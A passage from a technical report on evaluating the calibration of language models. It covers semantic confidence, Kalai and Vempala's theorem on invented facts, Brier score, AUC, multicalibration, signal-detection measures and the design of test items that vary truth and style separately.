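| Rome | "Rome" (6), "It's Rome" (4) | 10 | 20% |
| Berlin | "Berlin" (5) | 5 | 10% |

The semantic confidence is 70%, although no single wording makes up more than 28% of the sample. Paris is correct, but one correct answer isn't enough to tell whether 70% was the right confidence. To find out, the tester collects all the questions on which the largest group made up about 70% of the sample. If the largest group is right on 140 out of 200 such questions, the model is calibrated at that level, and if it is right on only 120, the model is overconfident by 10 points. The tester then draws the reliability diagram and computes the calibration error in the same way as for the forecaster.

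The measurement has its own errors. With 50 samples, a true share of 70% will typically come out between 64% and 76%. The largest share also runs high when a model has no clearly preferred answer. If it is evenly split between two answers, the larger group will average about 56% of the samples. Grouping answers also involves judgment. Nakkiran and colleagues could compare the final results of most mathematics answers as text, but for factual questions they used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to check whether two answers agreed. If it had treated "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, a model that always gave the same city would have appeared unsure.

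### Why training should produce calibration

Pretraining contains no explicit reward for being calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the next-token penalty rewards it indirectly. Take all the questions on which a model has 70% semantic confidence, and suppose its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment would help. Whenever the confidence is 70%, scale down every wording of the most common answer until they total 60%, and scale up everything else to 40%. If we count only whether the right answer is the model's most common one, the average penalty before the adjustment is

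0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696

and afterwards it is

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) = 0.673.

The rest of the penalty, which comes from the choice of wording, stays the same, so the adjustment lowers the total. Training works by lowering the penalty, so a well-trained model should already have made any adjustment this easy, and a model with no such adjustment left to make is calibrated.

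The condition "whenever the confidence is 70%" is difficult to meet. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do that, it must be able to predict how its own answers would divide between Paris, Rome and Berlin before it has written any of them, though it does not have to know which answer is correct.

Only part of this argument has been fully proved. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rescaling of its most common answers would lower its penalty. They assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement, which is plausible and supported by related theorems. They also argue that the rescaling is easy for a model that can predict its own answers, but they prove only that a small addition to such a model could carry it out. Whether training would find that addition remains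 open.

The argument leads to a prediction that a tester can check without an answer key. The team trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from a school mathematics question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

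### Which models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. (Their text has "Gemini" for Gemma, but all the Google models they list are Gemma.) The questions came from two mathematical sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five worked examples in each prompt set the style of the answer, which was a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out its steps before answering. The team measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between groups by averaging over neighbouring confidences.

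| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, phrase or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated, on all four sets |
| Base model, chain of thought | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Post-trained model, phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained model, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

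Among base models that answered directly, neither size nor accuracy had a visible effect on calibration. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. They got many questions wrong, but their answers to each of those questions varied.

The underconfidence with chain-of-thought reasoning arises partly because the model's most common answer is right more often than its individual attempts are. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, 30 of the 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right every time, but the semantic confidence is only 60%, so the calibration error is 40 points. A tester who looked only at that error might prefer a model that answers immediately and solves far fewer problems.

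To find out which kind of post-training harms calibration, the team compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the usual next-token penalty to example answers, were better calibrated than a third version trained further on preferences between answers, which was badly miscalibrated. We would expect this from the argument about the training penalty, but the comparison covers only one family of models. Earlier diagrams, published by OpenAI in 2023 and reprinted by Kalai and Vempala, similarly show GPT-4 close to the diagonal on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and further from it afterwards.

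All this is good evidence about base models up to 2025, but weaker evidence about the chatbots now in use, which have had more and different post-training. Their makers could settle whether these chatbots are calibrated, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no major model release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration.

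### Calibration to a body of text

Semantic confidence needs a question and a reference answer. Kalai and Vempala wanted a definition for a model that simply writes documents, with no prompt. In their setting each document contains at most one factoid, an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source of the training data contains factoid y, and g(y) the probability that a document written by the model contains it. The model is calibrated if, for every number z, the factoids it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in the source:

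E[p(y) | g(y) = z] = z

Under this definition, a model is calibrated if it produces claims at the rate people write them, whereas a forecaster is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. The formula for the model does not include truth, which enters only through a separate assumption that the training documents contain no falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026) observe in *Innovation* that a "fact" in this framework is whatever the source can produce. The two definitions are easy to confuse. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) explain calibration in words as the share of statements that are factual, although their formulas follow Kalai and Vempala.

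Kalai and Vempala use this definition to prove that a calibrated model must invent facts at a certain rate. Suppose a million training documents each report one lunch, and 200,000 of those lunches appear in only one document. If we set aside a document at random, there is a 20% chance that its lunch appears nowhere in the rest. The chance is almost the same for a new document, so about 20% of future documents will report lunches that are not in the training data. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model must match that rate, so about 20% of the documents it generates must also report lunches that are not in the training data. Nothing in the training data shows which of these lunches happened, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% will be invented.

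In full, with probability at least 1 − δ,

invention rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's output is from a calibrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio of true factoids to false ones is at most e^(−s). With a million documents, one true lunch for every million false ones and δ set to 1%, the last two terms subtract 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then make up at least 19% of the lunches it describes.

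The theorem is consistent with the finding that base models are semantically calibrated. If someone asks a base model for an obscure person's birthday 50 times, the answers may scatter across the year, with no date coming up more than two or three times. The model's semantic confidence is then about 5%, and its answers are almost always wrong, so it is close to calibrated. But a user who asks once sees a single precise date and no sign that the next attempt would have produced a different one.

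Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the invention rate climbed from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts from that share, also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. In fine-tuned language models, this cut invention by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups.

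### What the theorem assumes, and how to escape it

The theorem is about arbitrary facts. It doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, since a rule determines the answers, or why it would get facts wrong that appear many times in training. Titles of books and articles usually do appear many times, so the theorem doesn't explain made-up citations either. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the titles. The theorem also assumes that training documents are independent draws from a world that does not change, and that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true. The last assumption fails wherever there is a pattern to learn. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns the habit can correctly state what they ate on a day that is missing from its training data.

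The false possibilities must also far outnumber the true ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, which is too few. With δ at 1%, the third term of the formula is 82 percentage points, and the formula guarantees nothing. OpenAI's later version of the theorem covers this case and also allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated model will answer wrongly at least 18% of the time.

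Having "I don't know" available is not enough to avoid this, because a calibrated model uses the phrase only about as often as its training text does. A system that uses it more freely can escape. OpenAI's example is a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, provided the database is right. By the theorem it therefore cannot be calibrated to the text, where people answer far more often than they admit ignorance. In the forecaster's sense, however, its calibration can be perfect, since it answers only when it is certain and is always right when it does. The theorem's title is true of base models, but it leaves a developer free to build a system that is both honest about its confidence and free of inventions, at the cost of leaving many questions unanswered. (Whether developers have a reason to build one depends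 partly on how tests score a refusal to guess.)

Miscalibration alone doesn't help a model that keeps making new statements about arbitrary facts, either. Das and Srivastava show, under much the same assumptions, that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data, which they call innovation, will very probably produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Repeating training examples may have worked for Miao and Kearns because it moved probability towards facts already in the training data.

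### What people write and what is true

The theorem assumes a corpus without errors, but real corpora contain many. Suppose that 80% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a popular myth and 20% give the truth. A model that reproduces these proportions will give the myth in about 40 of 50 samples, and by Kalai and Vempala's definition it is perfectly calibrated. But its semantic confidence in the wrong answer is 80%, so over a hundred such questions its calibration error against the truth would be 80 percentage points.

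A mixed test can hide severe overconfidence on one group of questions. If a model is 80% confident in its answers to 100 questions and gets them all wrong, its confidence is 80 points too high. If the test also includes 900 questions on which the model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, it answers 720 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the overall error is only 8 points. This is one reason to check calibration within groups of texts as well as overall.

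TruthfulQA is the classic test of such misconceptions. According to *TriEval* (2026), researchers from Oxford University and OpenAI wrote its 817 questions to draw out confident false answers. One question asks which company makes "the objectively best razor a man can get". *DISCO* (2025) reports that models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training text. The right reply is that there is no objective answer. A model can repeat a slogan because it is the usual continuation, even if nothing presents it as science.

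These questions also show why base models are well calibrated on trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies that base models are calibrated to the answers the training text would supply. On TriviaQA, those answers mostly match the answer key, so a model calibrated to the text is also roughly calibrated to the truth. TruthfulQA is designed so that the text's answers differ from the true ones. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test calibration on TruthfulQA, but they say that miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory, which covers only questions resembling the training data.

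TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for years, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they have leaked into training data. A high score may therefore mean only that a model has seen the answers. Changing the format can also weaken the test. *TriEval* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012. The options are discovering the Higgs boson, launching the first satellite, inventing the World Wide Web and achieving nuclear fusion. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both chose the Higgs boson. None of the wrong options is a popular myth about that year, so choosing the right one shows recall more than resistance to a misconception.

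Krestnikov's mathematics experiments are a controlled version of the same problem. In them, a consistent false rule usually left small models with no preference for the truth. He also tested larger models, of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only how the false answers in the training data were chosen. These models gave false answers more probability when the answers were more predictable. When the models could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct answers' share of the probability fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it.

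Post-training can move a model away from its corpus and towards the truth. OpenAI cites evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chatbot that rejects a myth in all 50 samples matches what people write less closely than its base model did, and is better calibrated to what is true. Post-training has been found to break calibration, which is a loss on ordinary questions, but where most of the text is wrong, the training is meant to stop the model from matching it.

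### One name for several failures

Hu and colleagues extend the word "miscalibration" to many more failures of language models. They distinguish four forms, each with its own target:

| Form | What they assess | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Random choices | The distribution a prompt asks for | Llama-2-13B-chat puts over 60% of its probability on "5" when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
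| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | A model confidently counts two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of valid answers | A reference range, such as what people would write | Stories fall back on the same few clichés |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | Its actual success | A model spends nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

One recommendation is to ask, for any failure, what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should produce. This is useful because the tester has to name the target. Much of the confusion about whether language models are calibrated comes from not saying whether the target is the corpus or the truth.

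More broadly, Hu and colleagues claim that the four forms belong together. Some might object that these are separate problems with separate causes, such as gaps in knowledge for false claims and preference training for clichés. They reply that the usual remedies only work around a model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty. Looking up facts in a database, for example, doesn't improve a model's estimates of how reliable its own knowledge is, and a system that sends each question to a specialist model must itself be calibrated about which specialist to choose. This shows that every component that makes uncertain decisions needs calibrating, but not that the failures have a common cause, and the paper has no new experiments that could show that. Hu and colleagues at first describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal", but in answering the objection they write of a shared root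 that developers should target.

The four targets can also conflict. If 80% of people would repeat a myth, a model that matches the range of what people write must repeat it 80% of the time, so it cannot also match the truth. Hu and colleagues limit their distributional target to valid answers, which avoids the conflict only if someone has already decided which answers are valid.

Their advice to developers has the same difficulty. They say that base models are often very well calibrated and that post-training should stop destroying this. Tests by Nakkiran and colleagues support them for ordinary questions. But a base model is calibrated to its corpus, so a developer who preserved all of that calibration would also preserve the myths. One remedy they list, merging a post-trained model with its base model, could therefore bring some myths back. Rewards that compare a model's confidence with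 checked answers would avoid this, as long as the people who check the answers don't believe the myths.

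## Choosing scores: why good calibration is not enough

In the invented corpus, the model that answers 0.8 for every formal claim and 0.4 for every informal one is perfectly calibrated, although it uses only style. It also looks informative on two other common scores, the Brier score and AUC. A tester can detect this reliance on style by scoring formal and informal claims separately, or by building a set of claims in which style no longer predicts truth.

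### Scoring a model that reads only style

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. A lower score is better.

| Claims | Number | Confidence | Squared error per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | 400 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 16 |
| False, formal | 100 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 64 |
| True, informal | 200 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 72 |
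| False, informal | 300 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 48 |

The total is 200, which gives a Brier score of 0.20 for 1,000 claims. A model that always answers 0.6, the overall share of true claims, is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The style-only model is better by this measure because its score is lower.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formula that splits the Brier score into two parts. The first is the average squared calibration gap. The second is the variance in truth among claims with the same confidence, which falls as the model separates true claims from false ones. For the style-only model, the first part is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for formal claims and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for informal ones, or 0.20 on average.

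Because the Brier score adds the two parts together, it can rank models differently from calibration error. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to every claim that passes the content check from the start of the report, and 0 to every claim that fails. Since 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass, this overconfident model is wrong about 50 claims in 1,000, and its Brier score and calibration error are both 0.05. A tester who compared only calibration error would prefer the model that judges claims by style alone.

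AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 ways to pair a true claim with a false one. In 400 × 300 = 120,000 of these pairs the true claim is formal and the false one informal, so the true claim scores higher. In 200 × 100 = 20,000 pairs it scores lower. In the remaining 100,000 both claims have the same style and tie, which counts half:

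AUC = (120,000 + 50,000) / 240,000 = 0.71

AUC can show differences that calibration error misses. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares an internal confidence signal from Qwen2-VL with the confidence the model states. On clear images, the model was right 99% of the time and both signals were nearly always high, so their reliability diagrams looked the same. But the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.92 for the internal signal and 0.49 for stated confidence.

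AUC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If the style-only model gave confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, its AUC would still be 0.71, but its calibration error would be 0.385. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect AUC. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues for reporting both calibration and AUC, because a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. This is sound advice, but a tester who followed it on the invented corpus could still miss that the model ignores content.

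### Comparing claims within a style

The style-only model gives every formal claim the same confidence. If we compare only formal claims with each other, every pair ties and AUC is 0.5. The same is true of informal claims. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for how such results combine:

overall AUC = λ × (AUC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between groups)

Here λ is the share of true–false pairs in which both claims come from the same group. In the corpus, λ is 100,000 / 240,000 = 0.417. When the two claims differ in style, the true one scores higher in 120,000 of 140,000 pairs, an AUC of 0.857. Within a style, the AUC is 0.5. The formula gives 0.417 × 0.5 + 0.583 × 0.857 = 0.71, so all of the advantage over guessing comes from ranking formal claims above informal ones.

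The two kinds of AUC can differ widely. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a model's certainty about its tokens had an AUC of 0.799 overall for telling correct reasoning from incorrect, but only 0.583 among attempts at the same question. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall figure mostly reflected how well the measure told easy questions from hard ones. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling groups can even reverse the order of two methods, so that the one that does better in each group does worse overall.

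An AUC well above 0.5 within each style shows that the model isn't relying on style alone, but it doesn't prove that the model distinguishes true claims from false ones. Among formal claims, for example, true ones may have more citations than false ones, and a model could rank them by counting citations. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison for every suspected cue.

### Breaking the link between style and truth

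A tester can also expose the style-only model with a second set of 1,000 claims, in which half of the formal claims and half of the informal ones are true. The model still assigns a probability of 0.8 to each formal claim, which is 30 percentage points too high, and 0.4 to each informal claim, which is 10 points too low. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20. Its Brier score rises to 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every claim, and its AUC falls to 0.5.

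Part of that change could come from the drop in the overall share of true claims, from 60% to 50%, rather than from reliance on style. The calibration error of a model that always answers 0.6 would rise from 0 to 0.10, even though the model ignores style. The tester can avoid this problem by making 60% of the claims in each style true. The table compares three models on all these sets. The content-only model uses only the fallible check. It answers 97% for claims that pass and 7% for claims that fail, which are the shares of those claims that are true in the original corpus. As before, style does not affect how often true claims or false claims pass.

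| Set of claims and score | Always answers 0.6 | Reads only style | Reads only content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original: Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Original: AUC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Original: AUC within each style | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Half of each style true: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 60% of each style true: calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

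*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar result for real models. The models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and one task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On an ordinary test, a model with only 421 million parameters was the most accurate, at 96%. A second test, HANS, targets shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. ("If the doctor resigned, the nurse celebrated" doesn't imply that the doctor resigned.) Where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, the 421-million model and another with under a billion parameters were right only 16–21% of the time, and their calibration error on HANS as a whole reached about 0.18. Models with at least three billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.025 and 0.087.

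HANS is about grammar, and the sample had only 300 items, so these figures provide little evidence about how large models handle credibility cues. But they show that a model can score well on ordinary data while relying on a shortcut. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports a stronger pattern, in which language models that appeared well calibrated often relied on shortcuts more than other models did.

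### Calibration within groups

When a tester can't build a new set of claims and has to work with existing data, a stricter standard called multicalibration helps. A model is multicalibrated if its confidence matches the share of true claims at every level of confidence within every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, so a formal, cited claim about a medicine may belong to three of them. Without overlap, the problem would be trivial because one could calibrate each group separately, as Liu and Wu (2024) point out in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. In their tests on claims from model-written biographies, standard methods gave good calibration overall but not within subgroups defined by attributes such as the subject's gender.

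Large errors can cancel out within a group of answers that looks well calibrated. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) started with confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers that were already calibrated by topic. Among answers about computer security with scores of 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% for the other 53 answers, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

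The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. Grouping by style would not expose the style-only model on the original corpus, since its confidence is exactly right for formal claims and exactly right for informal ones. Groups based on content would expose it at once:

| Style and result of the content check | Claims | Confidence of the style-only model | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, passes | 385 | 80% | 99% |
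| Formal, fails | 115 | 80% | 17% |
| Informal, passes | 205 | 40% | 93% |
| Informal, fails | 295 | 40% | 3% |

Grouping claims by style would make the model that uses only content look worse than the one that uses only style. The content-only model assigns a probability of 7% to every claim that fails the check, but 17% of the formal claims that fail are true. Its calibration error is about 4 points within each style, while the style-only model's is zero. This happens because style is evidence of truth in the original corpus, and the content-only model doesn't use it. But a tester who wants to know whether a model uses content would draw the wrong conclusion from this comparison.

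### Correcting confidence group by group

Detommaso and colleagues adapted a procedure that repairs a model's confidence without retraining the model. It needs a starting confidence for each answer, a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and a list of groups. After rounding the confidences to a fixed grid, the procedure repeats three steps:

1. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, find the gap between the share of correct answers and the confidence.
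2. Square each gap and multiply it by the combination's share of the data, then pick the combination with the largest result.
3. Change the confidence of the answers in that combination to the share that is correct.

It stops when the remaining errors in every group are below a chosen limit. Apart from rounding, each correction lowers the Brier score on the marked data by the amount found in the second step.

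We can apply this procedure to the style-only model, with one group for claims that pass the content check and one for claims that fail. Informal claims that pass give the largest result, 0.205 × 0.527² = 0.057. Raising their confidence from 40% to 93% lowers the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.143. The next corrections move formal claims that fail from 80% to 17%, informal claims that fail from 40% to 3%, and formal claims that pass from 80% to 99%. The final Brier score is 0.045, slightly better than the content-only model's 0.047, because the corrected confidence uses both style and content. If the only groups were the two styles, there would be no gap to correct.

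Detommaso and colleagues propose two ways to form groups. A program can cluster prompts with similar meanings, or a language model can answer yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether it concerns mathematics. Either method could let style influence the groups again. A clustering program may put formal texts together, and a model asked whether a claim is well supported may be influenced by the claim's citations. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that searches for groups, so nobody has to define them by hand.

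How much groups help depends on how much new information they add. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Detommaso and colleagues reduced the average Brier score of four older models from 0.305 to 0.225. But a simple recalibration without groups reached 0.228, so most of the gain did not come from the groups. The basic version of their procedure did worse, at 0.252, because it fit chance patterns in small groups. Their better version makes corrections over larger sets of answers and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

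Fedorova and colleagues based groups on the model's reasoning. Adding these groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions. They also prove that, for procedures of this kind, extra groups can reduce the error only if they provide information about it that the existing groups lack. Style groups provide no such information when the model already answers by style.

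Even a perfectly calibrated score can be systematically underconfident on some cases and overconfident on others, an error researchers call grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that grouping loss is much harder to estimate than calibration error because it depends on the true probability of each case. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models, both in groups the researchers chose and in groups a program identified.

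Multicalibration also does not explain why a model makes its errors. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to a model that compares pairs of answers, and treats a preference for longer answers as miscalibration in the pairs where one answer is longer. The correction reduced these errors, and naming the groups explicitly reduced them further. But this cannot show that length caused the model's verdicts, since longer answers may differ in other ways. To find the cause, a tester has to change an answer's appearance while keeping its claim the same.

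### Separating discernment from readiness to agree

Suppose a tester gives a model the same true and false claims in two formats, one plain and one authoritative, and asks whether each claim is true.

| Format | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | −0.10 |
| Authoritative | 95% | 45% | 1.77 | −0.76 |

The authoritative format raises acceptance of true claims by 10 points and of false claims by 25 points (the cue effects). The truth effect, which is the difference in acceptance between true and false claims, therefore falls from 65 points to 50. If half the claims are true, accuracy falls from 82.5% to 75%. These drops alone do not show that the format makes the model worse at telling true claims from false ones.

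Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, offers another interpretation. It assumes that each claim gives the model some evidence, on average more for true claims, and that the model accepts a claim when the evidence is above a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a bell curve for true claims and another of equal width for false ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that the model is inclined to accept claims.

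Both come from the hit rate H, the share of true claims the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false claims it accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is 1.04. In plain format, d′ = 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88 and c = −½ × (1.04 − 0.84) = −0.10. In authoritative format, d′ = 1.64 − (−0.13) = 1.77 and c = −½ × (1.64 − 0.13) = −0.76.

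On this reading, the format mainly made the model more likely to agree and hardly changed its ability to tell true claims from false ones. The truth effect shrank because the model already accepted 85% of true claims, so acceptance had much less room to rise for true claims than for false ones. The small drop in d′ could easily be chance. If the tester drew separate samples of 100 true and 100 false claims for each format, random variation would typically shift the difference in d′ by about 0.3 and the difference in c by about 0.16.

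Two models can have the same accuracy but opposite tendencies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples. Dong and colleagues also warn that the criterion, c, depends on the mix of examples in a test. It is therefore meaningful to compare c between two formats of the same claims, but not between one model on medical claims and another on history.

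People show the same pattern. The game *Bad News* is meant to teach players to spot misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites a reanalysis of earlier experiments. In all but two cases, the reanalysis found that the game made players more reluctant to call headlines true but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Testing players only on false headlines would therefore have made the game look effective.

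A test of models can go wrong in the same way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had eight models choose the better of two answers and return a probability for each. The models tended to reject an answer with an invented citation. When the citation was on the worse answer, typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and when it was on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. Good calibration was no protection against such cues. On questions with a definite answer, most of the models had a calibration error of 0.10 or less, but rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. (The rewriting may also have made that answer less clear.)

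### When the two measures fail to separate

Separating sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (c) works only if d′ stays the same when the criterion moves. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on models judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. He told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI, which should change their readiness to say "AI" but not their ability to tell. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, and sensitivity stayed about the same. He calculated d′ from the models' probabilities because in many tests a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which would make d′ from yes-or-no answers very unreliable.

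The assumption that both curves have the same width is more doubtful. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured three models' confidence in their own answers to factual questions and found that the spread for wrong answers was only about 0.5 to 0.9 times the spread for right ones. If the spread for false claims were 0.6 times the spread for true ones, a model's d′ could fall with no loss of discernment. A model that accepted 85% of true claims and 20% of false ones might only become readier to agree. By the time it accepted 45% of false claims, it would accept 93% of true ones, and its d′ would have dropped from 1.88 to 1.59. The 95% in the worked case is above that 93%, so it would suggest a slight improvement.

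A version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads needs more data and can still mislead. Cacioli used it to compare Mistral-7B-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mistral had a higher calibration error (0.112 against 0.089) but higher sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39), and Cacioli concluded that it was the better discriminator. However, Mistral's AUC was lower (0.71 against 0.77), and he notes that its sensitivity figure depends on how he grouped the confidences. Calculating AUC requires no assumption about the shape of the curves, so a tester who has confidences as well as yes-or-no answers should calculate it for each format and check that it agrees with d′.

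If a model accepts every true claim or no false ones, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims. A model that accepts 50 out of 50 claims then has an acceptance rate of 50.5 / 51, or 99%.

### What each score can reveal

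| Score | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Confidence that is too high or too low on average at some level | A model that reads only style, or errors that cancel out |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined in one number | Which of the two is at fault, and whether the discrimination comes from style |
| Overall AUC | Whether true claims tend to score higher than false ones | Confidence on the wrong scale, and whether the ranking comes from style |
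| AUC within each style | Whether the model uses anything besides that style | Reliance on another cue, and confidence on the wrong scale |
| Calibration error where style does not predict truth | Confidence that depends on style | Reliance on a cue that still predicts truth in the new set |
| Calibration within groups | Errors that cancel in the overall figure | Errors that cut across the chosen groups, and the cause of any error |
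| d′ in each format | Whether a format changes the ability to tell true from false | A shift in readiness to agree, and small changes if the two spreads differ |
| c in each format | Whether a format makes the model readier to agree | Whether the model can tell true from false at all |

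## Building test items that vary truth and appearance separately

An authoritative format might make a model worse at telling true claims from false ones, or only more likely to agree with any claim. To find out which, a tester needs both true and false claims with and without that format. In this crossed design, each format has the same proportion of true claims, so the tester can measure the effects of format and truth separately. Several published tests lack one of the four combinations of format and truth, which limits what they can show.

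### Making the items

The claims need settled answers so that errors can be identified. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) drew the claims in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They started with 150 questions on health, psychology and economics, then used a language model to discard those whose wrong answers were all absurd, trivial or simple arithmetic errors, which left 142.

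Each claim then needs a true and a false version that differ as little as possible. For each question, the screening model picked the wrong answer that a reader would most easily mistake for the truth. One question describes a young man in shock from a stab wound to the chest, with swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The chosen wrong answer is thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. A second model wrote a confident passage supporting each answer. It received the same instructions both times and no label showing which answer was correct, so the instructions could not give the false passages a different tone. But a model that can answer medical questions can identify thoracentesis as wrong without a label, so the two passages may still differ in unintended ways.

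Next, the tester puts both versions into several formats. In this invented item, only the words in brackets vary between formats:

| Format | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Insulin is made in the pancreas. | Insulin is made in the spleen. |
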